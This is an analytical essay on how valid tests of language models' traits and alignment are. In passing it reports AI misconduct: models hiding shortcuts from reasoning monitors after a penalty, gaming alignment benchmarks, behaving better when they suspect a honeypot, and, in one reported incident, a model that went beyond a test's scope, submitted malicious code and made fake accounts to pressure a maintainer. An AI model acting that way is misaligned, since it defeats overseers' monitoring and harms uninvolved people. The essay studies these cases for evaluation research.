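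When Weckauff and colleagues showed the insecure-code model one of its own answers beside an alternative, it identified 97 per cent of its mostly harmless answers as its own, but only 14 per cent of its clearly harmful ones. This makes it less likely that the wording of the two descriptions alone caused the result.

The same insecure-code data thus led to apparently opposite findings in GPT-4.1 and Qwen, perhaps partly because the tests differed. The three Qwen models that always chose the well-behaved description still rated their own misalignment at 0.28 to 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over four question formats, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code rated their harmfulness at 0.36 on a similar scale. A choice between two descriptions cannot detect a change too small to alter the choice. On Borsboom's definition, the averaged rating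 may therefore be a valid test of misalignment in models for which the forced choice is useless.

### Learning the answers

A trained copy may score high because training taught it how to answer. Milano and Marocco's models learned to choose the number of an unhealthy response, and answering the depression inventory also means choosing the number of a statement, with higher numbers for worse symptoms. The random control shows that practice with the format was not enough to raise the score much, but a habit of picking the bleakest statement might be enough.

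Ordinary training may have a similar effect. *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report* (2026) compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants. In 62 of 67 pairs, this training increased self-descriptions involving warmth, absorption and meaning. The paper argues that the same training suppresses claims to experiences that companies regard as unsafe, even though models readily attribute those experiences to others.

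Disguising the questions can expose this problem. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) found that assistant training strengthened the patterns in models' answers to a well-known values questionnaire, but not in their answers to items that gave fewer clues to the value being tested. Researchers should also test behaviour in a separate conversation. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) points out that a model may act in line with its questionnaire answers only because they are still in its context.

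A stricter control would be a copy of the model trained only to describe itself as having the trait. If its behaviour stays the same but its score rises as much as the score of the copy trained on behaviour, a high score is poor evidence of the trait. Training can plausibly separate self-description from behaviour. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models trained to predict their own answers to particular prompts became no better at describing how they generally behave.

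This objection is weaker against Vaugrante and colleagues, because wrong trivia answers contain no self-descriptions to copy. They concede that their models may still have learned to call themselves misaligned without introspection. Weckauff and colleagues suggest that a model may adopt a malicious character, then answer questions about itself as that character would. If so, the character causes both the harmful behaviour and the self-description. That would be enough for validity on the causal-realist view, which does not require introspection.

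### Training that spreads

Fine-tuning often changes more than the intended trait. In an extreme case, known as emergent misalignment, training GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers made it more likely to encourage violence and reinforce stereotypes. A test that distinguishes the trained copy from the original might therefore be measuring dishonesty, hostility or a general willingness to break rules. The side effects also vary across questions and depend partly on the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before the narrow training to predict which questions it would later answer badly.

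A test of agreeableness would face a similar problem. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic*, a 2025 paper, used training replies that another model had rewritten to add reassurance and caring language, under instructions to preserve every fact. If the model trained on these replies scores higher than the original on an agreeableness questionnaire, the reason could be kindness or a greater readiness to tell users what they want to hear.

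To check whether a test measures kindness rather than agreement with users, researchers could train one copy of a model to be kind while contradicting users' mistakes, and another to endorse those mistakes in a curt tone. A test of kindness should give a high score only to the first copy. Milano and Marocco's negative model is a control of this sort.

### Trained traits and ordinary ones

A disposition that researchers train into a model in an afternoon may differ from one that emerges over months of ordinary training. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compared the activations of 33 narrowly trained models with those of the original models on the first few tokens of random web text. The average difference often revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. When the researchers added this difference to the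 activations of a model trained on false facts about baking, the model answered a request for a joke with something like a cake recipe.

A test may therefore detect a trained copy because the subject of its training is constantly active, which may not be so in a model that acquired the trait another way. Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the trace, though in some cases the model also learned the intended lesson less well. Researchers can mix in unrelated text as a control and see whether the test still separates the copies. They should also try the test on models that acquired the disposition without anyone intending it, as Højmark and colleagues did with the Redwood models.

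A test that works on models fine-tuned to differ in a trait may not work on models in general. Vaugrante and colleagues found a strong correlation among models they had trained to differ widely in harmfulness, whereas Contreras found almost none among ordinary models. The studies measured different traits, but we should expect some such gap even for a single trait, because correlations shrink when the trait varies less. The assistants a buyer compares would normally differ much less in harmfulness than the models Vaugrante and colleagues trained, so a test can pass the fine-tuning check and still be too noisy to rank them.

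### Fine-tuning and steering as evidence

Fine-tuning lasts and steering does not, so researchers can give a fine-tuned copy a long series of tests without intervening again. But further training can weaken a disposition that earlier training produced. After Højmark and colleagues trained their three models on the invented documents, the models sided with their targets between 37 and 46 per cent of the time, down from about 70 per cent. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) built steering permanently into the weights of five models and then trained them further. The further training undid much of the effect on behaviour but almost none of the change to the weights, so a disposition can weaken even when the weight change that produced it remains.

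Neither fine-tuning nor steering changes one trait at a time. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours affected the others in three models, and found widespread side effects. Sometimes steering towards one behaviour increased a second, but steering towards the second reduced the first. The similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of these effects, so researchers can't rule out side effects by checking that the directions differ. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods of controlling two Gemma models and found that side effects generally grew with the strength of steering. Researchers can lower the steering strength and see which effects disappear first. The nearest equivalent for fine-tuning is to test versions saved at different points in training.

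A fine-tuned model stays closer to normal operation than a steered one. It computes its answers without anyone altering its activations, whereas steering often needs vectors far larger than natural changes. The advantage is smaller for narrow training, which leaves a constant trace in the activations, much like a steering vector that is always on. Models saved during ordinary training, like the versions of o3, are closer still to normal use, but they are harder to compare because their abilities change along with their dispositions. Højmark and colleagues considered whether the later versions sided with the grader more often only because they reasoned for longer or learned the documents better, and concluded that neither explanation accounted for the change.

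## Do the consequences of testing a model bear on the test's validity?

Researchers steer and fine-tune models to find out what changes a test score. Companies and governments also act on scores, and their actions can change the model, people's beliefs about it, or what its later scores mean. By Messick's rule, a harmful effect counts against validity only if it comes from a flaw in the measurement. To apply this rule to models, we have to trace each harm to its source.

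### What people do with the scores

A single document can serve several purposes. According to Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 covers dangerous capabilities, alignment (whether the model reliably acts as intended) and the model's welfare. Anthropic also publishes periodic risk reports. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company's rating of the risk from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low". People also form beliefs about a model from its published scores, and developers use scores to decide what to train next.

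These are invented examples of how each use could do harm:

| Use of the scores | Possible harm | A flaw in measurement if | Not a flaw in measurement if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding on release | The model attacks a user's computer | The test missed the tendency | The test found it and the company released the model anyway |
| Reporting risk | Officials relax controls too soon | Scores looked safe for reasons unrelated to safety | Scores were accurate but officials ignored other dangers |
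| Claims about welfare | A company spends heavily on relieving "pain" | The pain score reflects something else | The model is in pain, but the remedy does not work |
| Public beliefs | People confide in an "agreeable" model that treats them coldly | The model only describes itself as agreeable | The model is agreeable, but a hacker steals the conversations |
| Further training | The model learns to hide bad behaviour | Hiding it improves the score | The behaviour really stops, but the model becomes less useful |

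### When a score becomes a training target

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a real case of the last kind. While training a model, Google accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the text in which the model reasons through a task. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

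Suppose that a developer had been using the number of openly discussed shortcuts to measure how often the model takes them. That number is

D = pT

Here T is the number of shortcuts the model takes and p is the proportion it mentions. If p stays the same between versions of the model, D falls only when T falls. Suppose a model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90, and after a penalty it takes 80 and mentions 40. The developer's count, D, has fallen by 56 per cent, but the model takes only 20 per cent fewer shortcuts.

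Before the penalty, the causal path runs one way, from the model's tendency to take shortcuts to the shortcuts it takes, then to its written reasoning and the count. The penalty adds a path back from the reasoning to the model's weights. Training can then lower the penalty by making the model either take fewer shortcuts or mention fewer of them. The habit of mentioning shortcuts was a background condition, but it now differs between versions of the model and affects the count.

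Under Messick's rule, a developer who releases a model because of the lower count and so causes harm has been misled by construct-irrelevant variance. Guion's golf-ball test was flawed from the start, but here using the measure created the flaw. The count might have been valid when a researcher checked it before the penalty, but invalid a week later.

Coaching for school tests has a similar effect, but a penalty in training acts directly on the text that the evaluator reads. The problem extends beyond written reasoning. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, says it is hard to tell whether companies' training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks the companies report results on. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) has a section on this risk, which it calls "Goodharting" after Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less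 useful once people make it a target. Similarly, a company that rewarded a model for high scores on an agreeableness questionnaire could teach it to describe itself more flatteringly without making it kinder.

Developers can protect a measure by keeping it out of training. Google cites the case as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can also compare the measure with another kind of evidence, such as the code the model wrote, which may contain shortcuts that its reasoning does not mention.

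### Models that suspect a test

Models often notice that someone may be testing them. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Messick warned that stray clues in a test's format can make it easy for people for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to measure. He thought this especially important for "authentic" simulations of real-world tasks, because their rich context supplies many clues. Alignment evaluations are often such simulations. If a model behaves well because a company's name looks made up, its good score is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real company.

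However, suspicion matters only if it changes what the model does, and the 96 per cent figure doesn't show that it does. cheema (2026) makes this complaint about the Mythos 5.2 system card in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Anthropic examined the model's internal activity during automated audits and judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for its earlier Opus 5.5. But cheema finds almost no estimate of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

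A small experiment measured the effect directly in a related model, Claude Fable 5.2. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, used a honeypot, a task designed to tempt a model to cheat, and added one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The proportion of runs in which the model took a shortcut was:

| Model | Without the line | With the line |
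|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

The newer model looks better by 23 percentage points without the line and by 46 with it, so half of the larger gap comes from the models' different reactions to that sentence. Fable 5.2 also cheated on an ordinary programming task whose grading had exploitable flaws. It cheated about a third as often as Opus 5.5 across a set of honeypots, but peralice thinks the two exploit weak grading about equally often elsewhere. These results come from a couple of days' work, and peralice calls them very tentative. If they hold up, the honeypots partly measure how well a model recognises honeypots.

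Suspicion can also make a model look worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety evaluations with their behaviour in comparable situations in real use. All six succeeded less often in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for did. A correct description raised success rates substantially, and an incorrect one lowered them substantially. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong purpose in their reasoning. In Messick's terms, a clue to the right purpose can make the test irrelevantly easy, and a misleading clue can make it irrelevantly hard. The line that peralice added both announced a test and hinted at its purpose, which may be why it had an effect when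 OpenAI's plain announcement did not.

Some bad results should still count even when the model says it is in a simulation. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Claude Mythos 5 a security challenge with internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the test's intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it.

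Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that its targets were part of the simulation. If that belief caused the attacks, they would be poor evidence of a willingness to harm real people. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) examined this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the scenario. The model's reasons for thinking its targets were simulated were invalid, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues also intervened on the suspected irrelevant cause by telling the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

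In the replays, newer Claude models attacked less and more often said that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. If awareness explains it, and a company released one of these models because of its score, any resulting attacks would count against the score's validity. If training made the models safer, the score would correctly indicate that they are safer.

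### Test results in a safety argument

Anthropic rarely bases a claim about safety on one score. Its *Risk Report* (2026) reads much like one of Kane's interpretive arguments. The report claims, among other things, that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe undetected misalignment is very unlikely. The last claim depends partly on alignment tests and partly on experience with earlier models and the training process. The report also makes claims about whether safeguards would limit the damage.

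METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July 2026, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough, rather than because safeguards or alignment training had worked. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

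The conclusion about risk can therefore be right even if the alignment tests provide little support for it. If Anthropic uses the models for a year without a catastrophe, that will not validate the tests, because models too weak to cause one would produce the same outcome whether or not they were aligned. This distinction will matter more as models improve, because the argument will no longer be able to rely on their limited ability and will have to rely more on safeguards and the alignment tests.

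If a catastrophe followed, Messick's rule would require investigating its source. The tests may have left out situations where the model behaves badly, which would be construct underrepresentation, or the model may have behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. Either would count against interpreting its scores as a measure of alignment. If the tests were accurate but a safeguard failed, the harm would not count against that interpretation.

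METR's reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A member of the public and a METR reviewer could therefore interpret the same test results differently, and one interpretation would be less justified than the other. Messick's account easily accommodates this because it assesses interpretations.

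METR also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of how far AI could automate AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agrees that the risk of catastrophe was low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests of this ability had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to separate them. Here the flaw is clear on the causal-realist view too, because near the top of such a test, a further increase in ability no longer causes an increase in the score. The test therefore can't show whether a model has passed a higher threshold.

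### Personality, pain and anxiety

Calling a score "anxiety" makes a factual claim and also suggests what people should do. If a model is anxious, perhaps someone should comfort it or stop giving it distressing work, but if it merely tends to write worried sentences, its developer may only need to change the model's style. These are value implications in Messick's sense, and he wanted researchers to check whether the evidence supports both them and the narrower claim about the trait.

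peralice's post illustrates how much depends on the label. Its original title called Fable 5.2 "Very, Very Paranoid". After a reader's comment, peralice became less sure of that and retitled the post with "Situational Awareness". Both titles describe a model whose behaviour changes when a prompt mentions a benchmark, but the first suggests a disorder and the second an ability.

The word "pain" has stronger implications than either. Ferrara's "pain" direction may represent something closer to self-reproach. A welfare assessment that reported the direction's effects as pain might lead a company to limit certain conversations, or persuade users that they had hurt the model. Calling the same effects "a change in word choice" would suggest that there is no cause for concern, which the evidence doesn't establish either. The label "valence" has the same problem in the study of a "good outcome" direction,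 whose readings depended on what the model had been led to expect.

"Personality" sounds milder, but it implies a lasting character that appears in many situations. People who read that a model has an agreeable personality may expect it to be patient when they disagree with it. If the questionnaire measures only how the model describes itself, the evidence never supported that expectation, and by Messick's rule their disappointment counts against the interpretation that led to it. If the model really is patient and people become too attached to it, the harm is a reason for companies to be careful in how they offer the model, but people still interpreted the score correctly.

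Messick suggested guarding against hidden values by adopting several value perspectives and using each to think of rival hypotheses. For example, someone worried about neglecting a suffering model might ask whether training had suppressed its reports of pain, while someone worried about companies exploiting sympathy might ask whether training had taught the model to sound hurt. Researchers can test both hypotheses, but a team with only one of these worries might not think of the other hypothesis.

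### The causal-realist reply

A causal realist can accept all of this without including consequences in validity. In Google's training run, the penalty changed what causes the measure. At every point there is a fact about whether the model's tendency to take shortcuts affects the count, and how much its habit of mentioning them does. A model's suspicion that it is being tested also affects its scores, and experiments can estimate by how much. Whether to release a model depends on its abilities, the safeguards and the alternatives, none of which is a property of an alignment test. Whether "pain" is the right word depends on what the test detects and what pain is, and what people owe to a model in pain is an ethical question.

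Messick's rule even seems to need the realist's distinction. To decide whether a flaw in the measurement caused a harm, an investigator must already know what counts as such a flaw, and cannot define it by the harm. The harm is then evidence that helps the investigator find the flaw.

Keeping the questions apart also has practical advantages. METR's reviewers did not combine risk and alignment in one verdict, so they could agree that risk was low while rejecting much of the case for alignment. A company that wants to release a model benefits from a favourable overall judgment and may be tempted to let a year without harm make up for weak tests, which is harder to do when the questions are answered separately.

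Messick answered the objection that consequences and values overburden the concept of validity by saying that values had always been part of testing and that the unified view opens them to debate. That is a good reason to discuss values, but a realist can discuss them too. Values influence which attribute a developer chooses to test, but whether the test detects that attribute is a separate question. The realist reply seems to me at least as strong as Messick's on what the word "validity" means.

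### What evaluators would miss

The separation works only if somebody answers the other questions. Evaluators who left them out would lose ethical guidance and would also lose track of when a validation has expired. Messick included potential consequences in his account, although they are hard to forecast, because anticipating side effects tells people where to look for them. An evaluator who asks what a developer will do with a score can predict that the developer may start training the model to raise it, and can set aside a second measure before that happens.

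They would also lose evidence about what the scores mean. Someone has to follow the model after the test to find differences between its behaviour in tests and in real use, like those that Hsu and Arnesen measured. An evaluator who considered the job finished once the model was scored would have no reason to look for them.

A test's name might go unchecked. The person who builds a "pain" test can leave its moral implications to ethicists, and the ethicists may assume that the test detects pain. Someone has to compare the name with the evidence before a company or the public acts on it, and the evaluator usually knows the evidence best.

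Finally, no one at Google would have learned of the problem from the causal-realist verdict alone. The count remained a valid test of shortcut-taking in Borsboom's sense, both before and after the penalty, as long as taking more shortcuts still led the model to discuss more of them. A realist who also examined the quality of the measurement could have found the problem, but would have needed to know that the penalty was acting on the model's reasoning.

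## Which conception of validity do researchers who test language models defend?

Researchers who test language models do not agree on a conception of validity, and many never state one. Sühr et al. and Peereboom et al. adopted Borsboom's definition. In *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, the philosopher Freiesleben (2026) compares the rival accounts and prefers the oldest, Cronbach and Meehl's. The paper is about capabilities such as reasoning, but its argument would apply to agreeableness in much the same way.

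### The case for networks

Freiesleben objects that the causal-realist view requires too much. It is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an internal attribute, beyond behaving as a good reasoner would. Freiesleben thinks realists have to supply the strong evidence needed to infer a hidden attribute from behaviour.

Messick and Kane avoid this burden by asking only whether the evidence supports an interpretation. But arguing from a benchmark score to "this model reasons well" requires an account of what reasoning is, and Freiesleben finds that Messick and Kane offer little help with that. Kane himself accepts that inferences about theoretical constructs usually need support from a nomological network. Freiesleben also repeats the complaint that validity becomes unmanageably broad once it includes ethics and consequences.

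Networks are meant to be a middle position because they give meaning to a construct without requiring it to refer to anything inside the model. For reasoning, Freiesleben would start from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities, which has narrow tasks such as continuing number sequences at the bottom, broad capabilities such as reasoning and working memory in the middle, and a general factor at the top. Researchers would build a benchmark for each task, check that its items are representative and that it agrees with other benchmarks of the same task, and average the task scores into a reasoning score. They would then test many models and check whether, for example, reasoning scores rise with working memory scores but are unrelated to emotional intelligence scores.

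If the correlations differ from those expected, Freiesleben would usually blame the benchmarks before the nomological network, because benchmark design is still immature. This is sensible for now, but a researcher who always did so would never conclude that the human theory doesn't fit models, even if it doesn't. Freiesleben accepts that the theory may not fit, but starts from it partly because users will take "reasoning" to mean what it means for people.

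### Three realist replies

A realist might reply that interpretability research, which studies models' internal workings, is finding real mechanisms. Freiesleben considers the evidence fragmentary. Researchers have found mechanisms for addition, facts about Paris and the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge, but nothing comparable for reasoning.

Steering experiments weaken this answer somewhat, since they have produced graded changes in broad dispositions such as extraversion and stated confidence. They have not yet shown that the directions they use are the attributes they are named after. A direction can also pass validation tests but have little effect on a model's answers. Sampedro Mazon, Yoon and Saad (2026), in *What Roles Do System Prompts Really Assign?*, extracted directions for six occupations and validated them in Cronbach and Meehl's sense. The directions were stable across repeated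 extractions, distinguished a mergers lawyer from a professor of corporate law, and were consistent on questions inside and outside each role's field. Injecting them raised the share of answers that were coherent and fully in role by up to 22.8 percentage points in Qwen, but by at most 7 in Llama, whose directions had passed the same tests.

That result counts against treating the Llama directions as the cause of the behaviour, but they could still measure the assigned role without causing it. Interpretability research therefore still lacks the robust link between internal structure and complex behaviour that Freiesleben asks for. When evidence is weak, we should withhold a verdict on the test, but we need not give up Borsboom's definition of validity.

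Another realist might accept that nobody can measure such attributes if models don't have them, and stop talking about models' capabilities. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, because capability words help people describe and predict what models do. But a realist can still report that a benchmark predicts which models will fill in tax forms correctly, without adding that it measures reasoning. The realist gives up the suggestion that the model also has whatever else goes with reasoning in people, which Freiesleben warns that users readily assume.

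On the last reply, a capability is the behaviour itself. Freiesleben answers that one behaviour generally does not cause another. A model's success on tasks about other people's beliefs may correlate with its success on reasoning tasks, but does not cause it. Without causes, the realist has only a pattern of associations, which is a network.

This overlooks an option between a hidden component and a set of behaviours. A disposition can be a lasting property, spread over many of the model's weights, that helps to produce behaviour on both kinds of task. Højmark and colleagues trained models to please a grader and then tested them on new tasks, and the models seem to have acquired a disposition of this kind. One behaviour can also cause another in a chat model, because earlier answers affect later ones.

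### More tests, same ambiguity

Borsboom objected that psychology's nomological networks are too sparse to single out one attribute. Freiesleben replies that this is a practical limit. Psychologists can give one person only a limited number of tests, but researchers can easily give a model hundreds.

Whether that helps depends on why the scores correlate. Suppose that the standardised score on benchmark j is

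xⱼ = λⱼF + eⱼ

where F is a common factor and the errors eⱼ are independent. Two benchmarks then correlate at λⱼλₖ, so if every λ is 0.9, every correlation is 0.81. F might be reasoning ability, or it might be the size of the model. Ten benchmarks give 45 correlations and a hundred give 4,950, and all of them fit both readings. The extra benchmarks show more precisely where each model stands on F, but not what F is.

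Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed results from a public leaderboard and found that the dominant factor in a standard factor model appeared to be a proxy for model size. Psychologists' factor models don't include such a variable, because people have no parameter count. Kearns got better results from a statistical model in which size influences capabilities and capabilities influence scores, with some measurement error. The improvement came from these assumptions about what influences what, and required no additional benchmarks.

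Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept 48 benchmarks for most analyses. Model rankings on reasoning benchmarks correlated about as strongly with rankings on knowledge benchmarks as with rankings on other reasoning benchmarks. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory predicts that different abilities will correlate, but tests of the same ability should still correlate more. In a subset covering reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared scoring format predicted the correlation between two benchmarks better than a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). Desai and colleagues did not first remove the effect of general ability, so it may be hiding finer distinctions.

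Their study also shows that networks can help check what a test measures. One popular test of social bias tells the model that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that the question can't be answered, so a model may fail because of prejudice or poor reasoning. Model rankings on this test matched rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than those on other bias benchmarks, which is a good reason to doubt its label as a bias test.

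Desai and colleagues found the clearest separation between refusal (declining harmful requests) and over-refusal (declining harmless ones). Models that did well on one tended to do badly on the other, but a single trait, readiness to refuse, would produce the same negative correlation. Their item-level check does not settle whether there are one or two traits, because its single-trait version cannot represent an inverse relation unless one set of scores is reversed first.

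Borsboom's objection therefore still holds for attributes that vary together across the available models. Researchers can separate such attributes only by intervening or by testing models in which the attributes do not vary together, such as models of equal size that differ in training.

### One framework that joins the accounts and one that separates them

*From Prompts to Constructs* combines Messick's and Borsboom's conceptions of validity. It keeps the five sources of evidence in the professional standards and places Borsboom's two conditions under response processes, to avoid "measurement phantoms", regularities in a model's output that researchers mistake for psychological phenomena. In one example, models appeared to have humanlike moral preferences, but many of these reversed when other researchers relabelled the options "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

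Researchers need more evidence for stronger claims. If they use a model to label anxious sentences, they need only show that the labels are accurate and consistent. If they say that the model itself is anxious, they also need evidence about the construct of anxiety. To claim that the model simulates anxious people, they must show that it matches human data even when the prompt and task change. To claim that it explains human anxiety, they need evidence that its internal processes are informative about people's.

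The two traditions partly conflict. Messick lets researchers make up for one missing kind of evidence with others, but if validity requires the attribute to exist and affect the score, no number of correlations can make up for its absence. Under the framework, a measure can't be more valid than it is reliable, which Borsboom denies. The framework also includes a warning that a model answers by predicting tokens, not by the psychological process the test assumes. This is a fair reason not to take answers at face value, but token prediction describes what the model outputs, and the computation behind a prediction could still include something like a trait.

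In *Measurement to Meaning*, by contrast, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) distinguish five kinds of validity: content, criterion, construct, external and consequential. They follow Lissitz and Samuelsen in rejecting Messick's view that all of these are aspects of construct validity. Salaudeen also co-wrote the paper by Sühr and colleagues that adopts Borsboom's definition, so the same researcher may use different conceptions in different papers.

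Which kind of validity matters most depends on the claim. Suppose a model does well on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer who claims that the model can answer such questions mainly has to show that the set covers the subjects and that the result carries over to other settings. A developer who claims that it would also do well in a doctoral qualifying exam has to show that the two scores correlate. Only a claim about general reasoning requires full construct validation. Salaudeen and colleagues want a nomological network for that, which they say AI research still lacks.

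This view is practical because it lets people draw modest conclusions from imperfect tests. A benchmark that predicts exam results is valid for that purpose even if nobody knows what it measures. Borsboom would call the benchmark a useful predictor but would not call it valid. Cizek and Messick would both object to "consequential validity".

### What benchmark papers report

Most researchers who build tests for models do much less than any of these frameworks asks. In Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading machine-learning and language-processing conferences between 2018 and 2024:

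| What the benchmark papers did | Share |
|---|---|
| Defined what they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others of its kind | 35.2% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8 per cent of cases, meaning that the phenomenon had many possible definitions or no clear one. Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. The figure in the second row is generous, because an argument that the tasks resembled real ones was enough to count as evidence.

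The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and most papers had only one main reviewer. When two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). These limitations probably don't change the overall findings, but the reported figures are less precise than their decimal places imply.

Bean and colleagues define construct validity as the degree to which a score provides evidence for claims about a phenomenon, which is close to Messick's definition. They make eight recommendations, including defining the phenomenon, controlling for unrelated skills, checking whether models saw the items in training, and analysing errors. They do not recommend intervening on a model to see whether the attribute affects the score, so benchmark builders could follow all eight recommendations without addressing Borsboom's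 question of whether it does.

### A shopping questionnaire for models

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran the statistics that psychologists use to validate questionnaires. They chose the Technology Acceptance Model, a theory that people will use a technology if they find it useful and easy to use. They used 13 statements about Amazon's product recommendations, each rated from 1 to 7. Five were about usefulness, four about ease of use and four about the intention to keep buying from Amazon.

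Li and colleagues gave the questionnaire to 248 people and ran it 500 times on each of four models. The models' answers hardly varied, even at different temperatures, so the researchers started each run by picking a statement at random and assigning it a random answer. The model then answered the other statements in random order, with all the previous answers in its context.

They first checked that statements about the same construct went together. All the models passed except LLaMA-2, whose answers about buying had a Cronbach's alpha of only 0.41. All four passed a check that the three constructs were distinct. Li and colleagues then estimated how strongly usefulness and ease of use predicted the intention to buy:

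| Respondents | Weight of usefulness | Weight of ease of use | Variation in intention explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.39 | 0.11 | 18% |
| GPT-4o | 0.46 | 0.30 | 44% |
| LLaMA-2 | 0.30 | 0.21 | 20% |
| LLaMA-3 | 0.46 | 0.19 | 37% |
| People | 0.22 | 0.65 | 60% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the models' answers generally met the criteria for validity, and that the newer models did better. They count the weights as matching people's because all of them are positive and statistically significant. But for people, ease of use mattered about three times as much as usefulness, whereas every model gave usefulness the greater weight.

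A network theorist would see partial support, because the links have the same signs as in the human network but different strengths. Either the questionnaire or the network therefore needs revision for models. Freiesleben would also want links to other constructs and to different kinds of benchmarks. Here, every link is between two sets of ratings from the same conversation, and the analysis doesn't include any respondent's purchases.

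On the unified view, validity depends on how one interprets the results. They give some support to the claim that these models can roughly imitate how people's opinions about shopping relate to one another, which is close to what Li and colleagues mean by psychological reasoning. They give almost no support to the claim that GPT-4o finds recommendations useful. Consequences would also matter if a retailer used the models as simulated customers, because it would spend money on making recommendations more useful when its real customers cared more about ease.

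A causal realist would ask what made the scores differ between runs. The models and the statements stayed the same, so the differences must come largely from the random first answer and the order of the statements. If the first answer is a 2 for usefulness, the model may keep giving low numbers to match. All 13 statements are positively worded, so a tendency to repeat similar numbers would also make the answers correlate, although it would not explain why answers to statements on the same topic correlated most. Nothing in the study suggests that a lasting opinion about recommendations caused the differences or the correlations. The realist would not single out LLaMA-2 for its low alpha, since the other models' higher alphas are no better evidence that such an opinion exists.

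### Can the accounts be combined?

These verdicts answer somewhat different questions, so perhaps researchers don't have to choose between them. Freiesleben mentions proposals by the philosopher Brian Hood and by Kane to treat the accounts as complementary. Networks would supply the theory of a construct, researchers would add causal claims where the evidence allows, and Messick's and Kane's approach would cover how people interpret and use the scores.

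Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, defends a similar division of labour against Freiesleben's criticism of Kane. Reynolds uses Kane's method to check the steps from a score to a decision, not to define reasoning. The claim that a model can reason needs separate support, whether from networks, processes or causes. Even if that claim is supported, it does not show that a product built on the model will work, or that the people reviewing its output will catch its mistakes. In Reynolds's example, companies advertised legal research tools as free of invented content because of how they had built them, but a later evaluation found such content in more than 17 per cent of queries.

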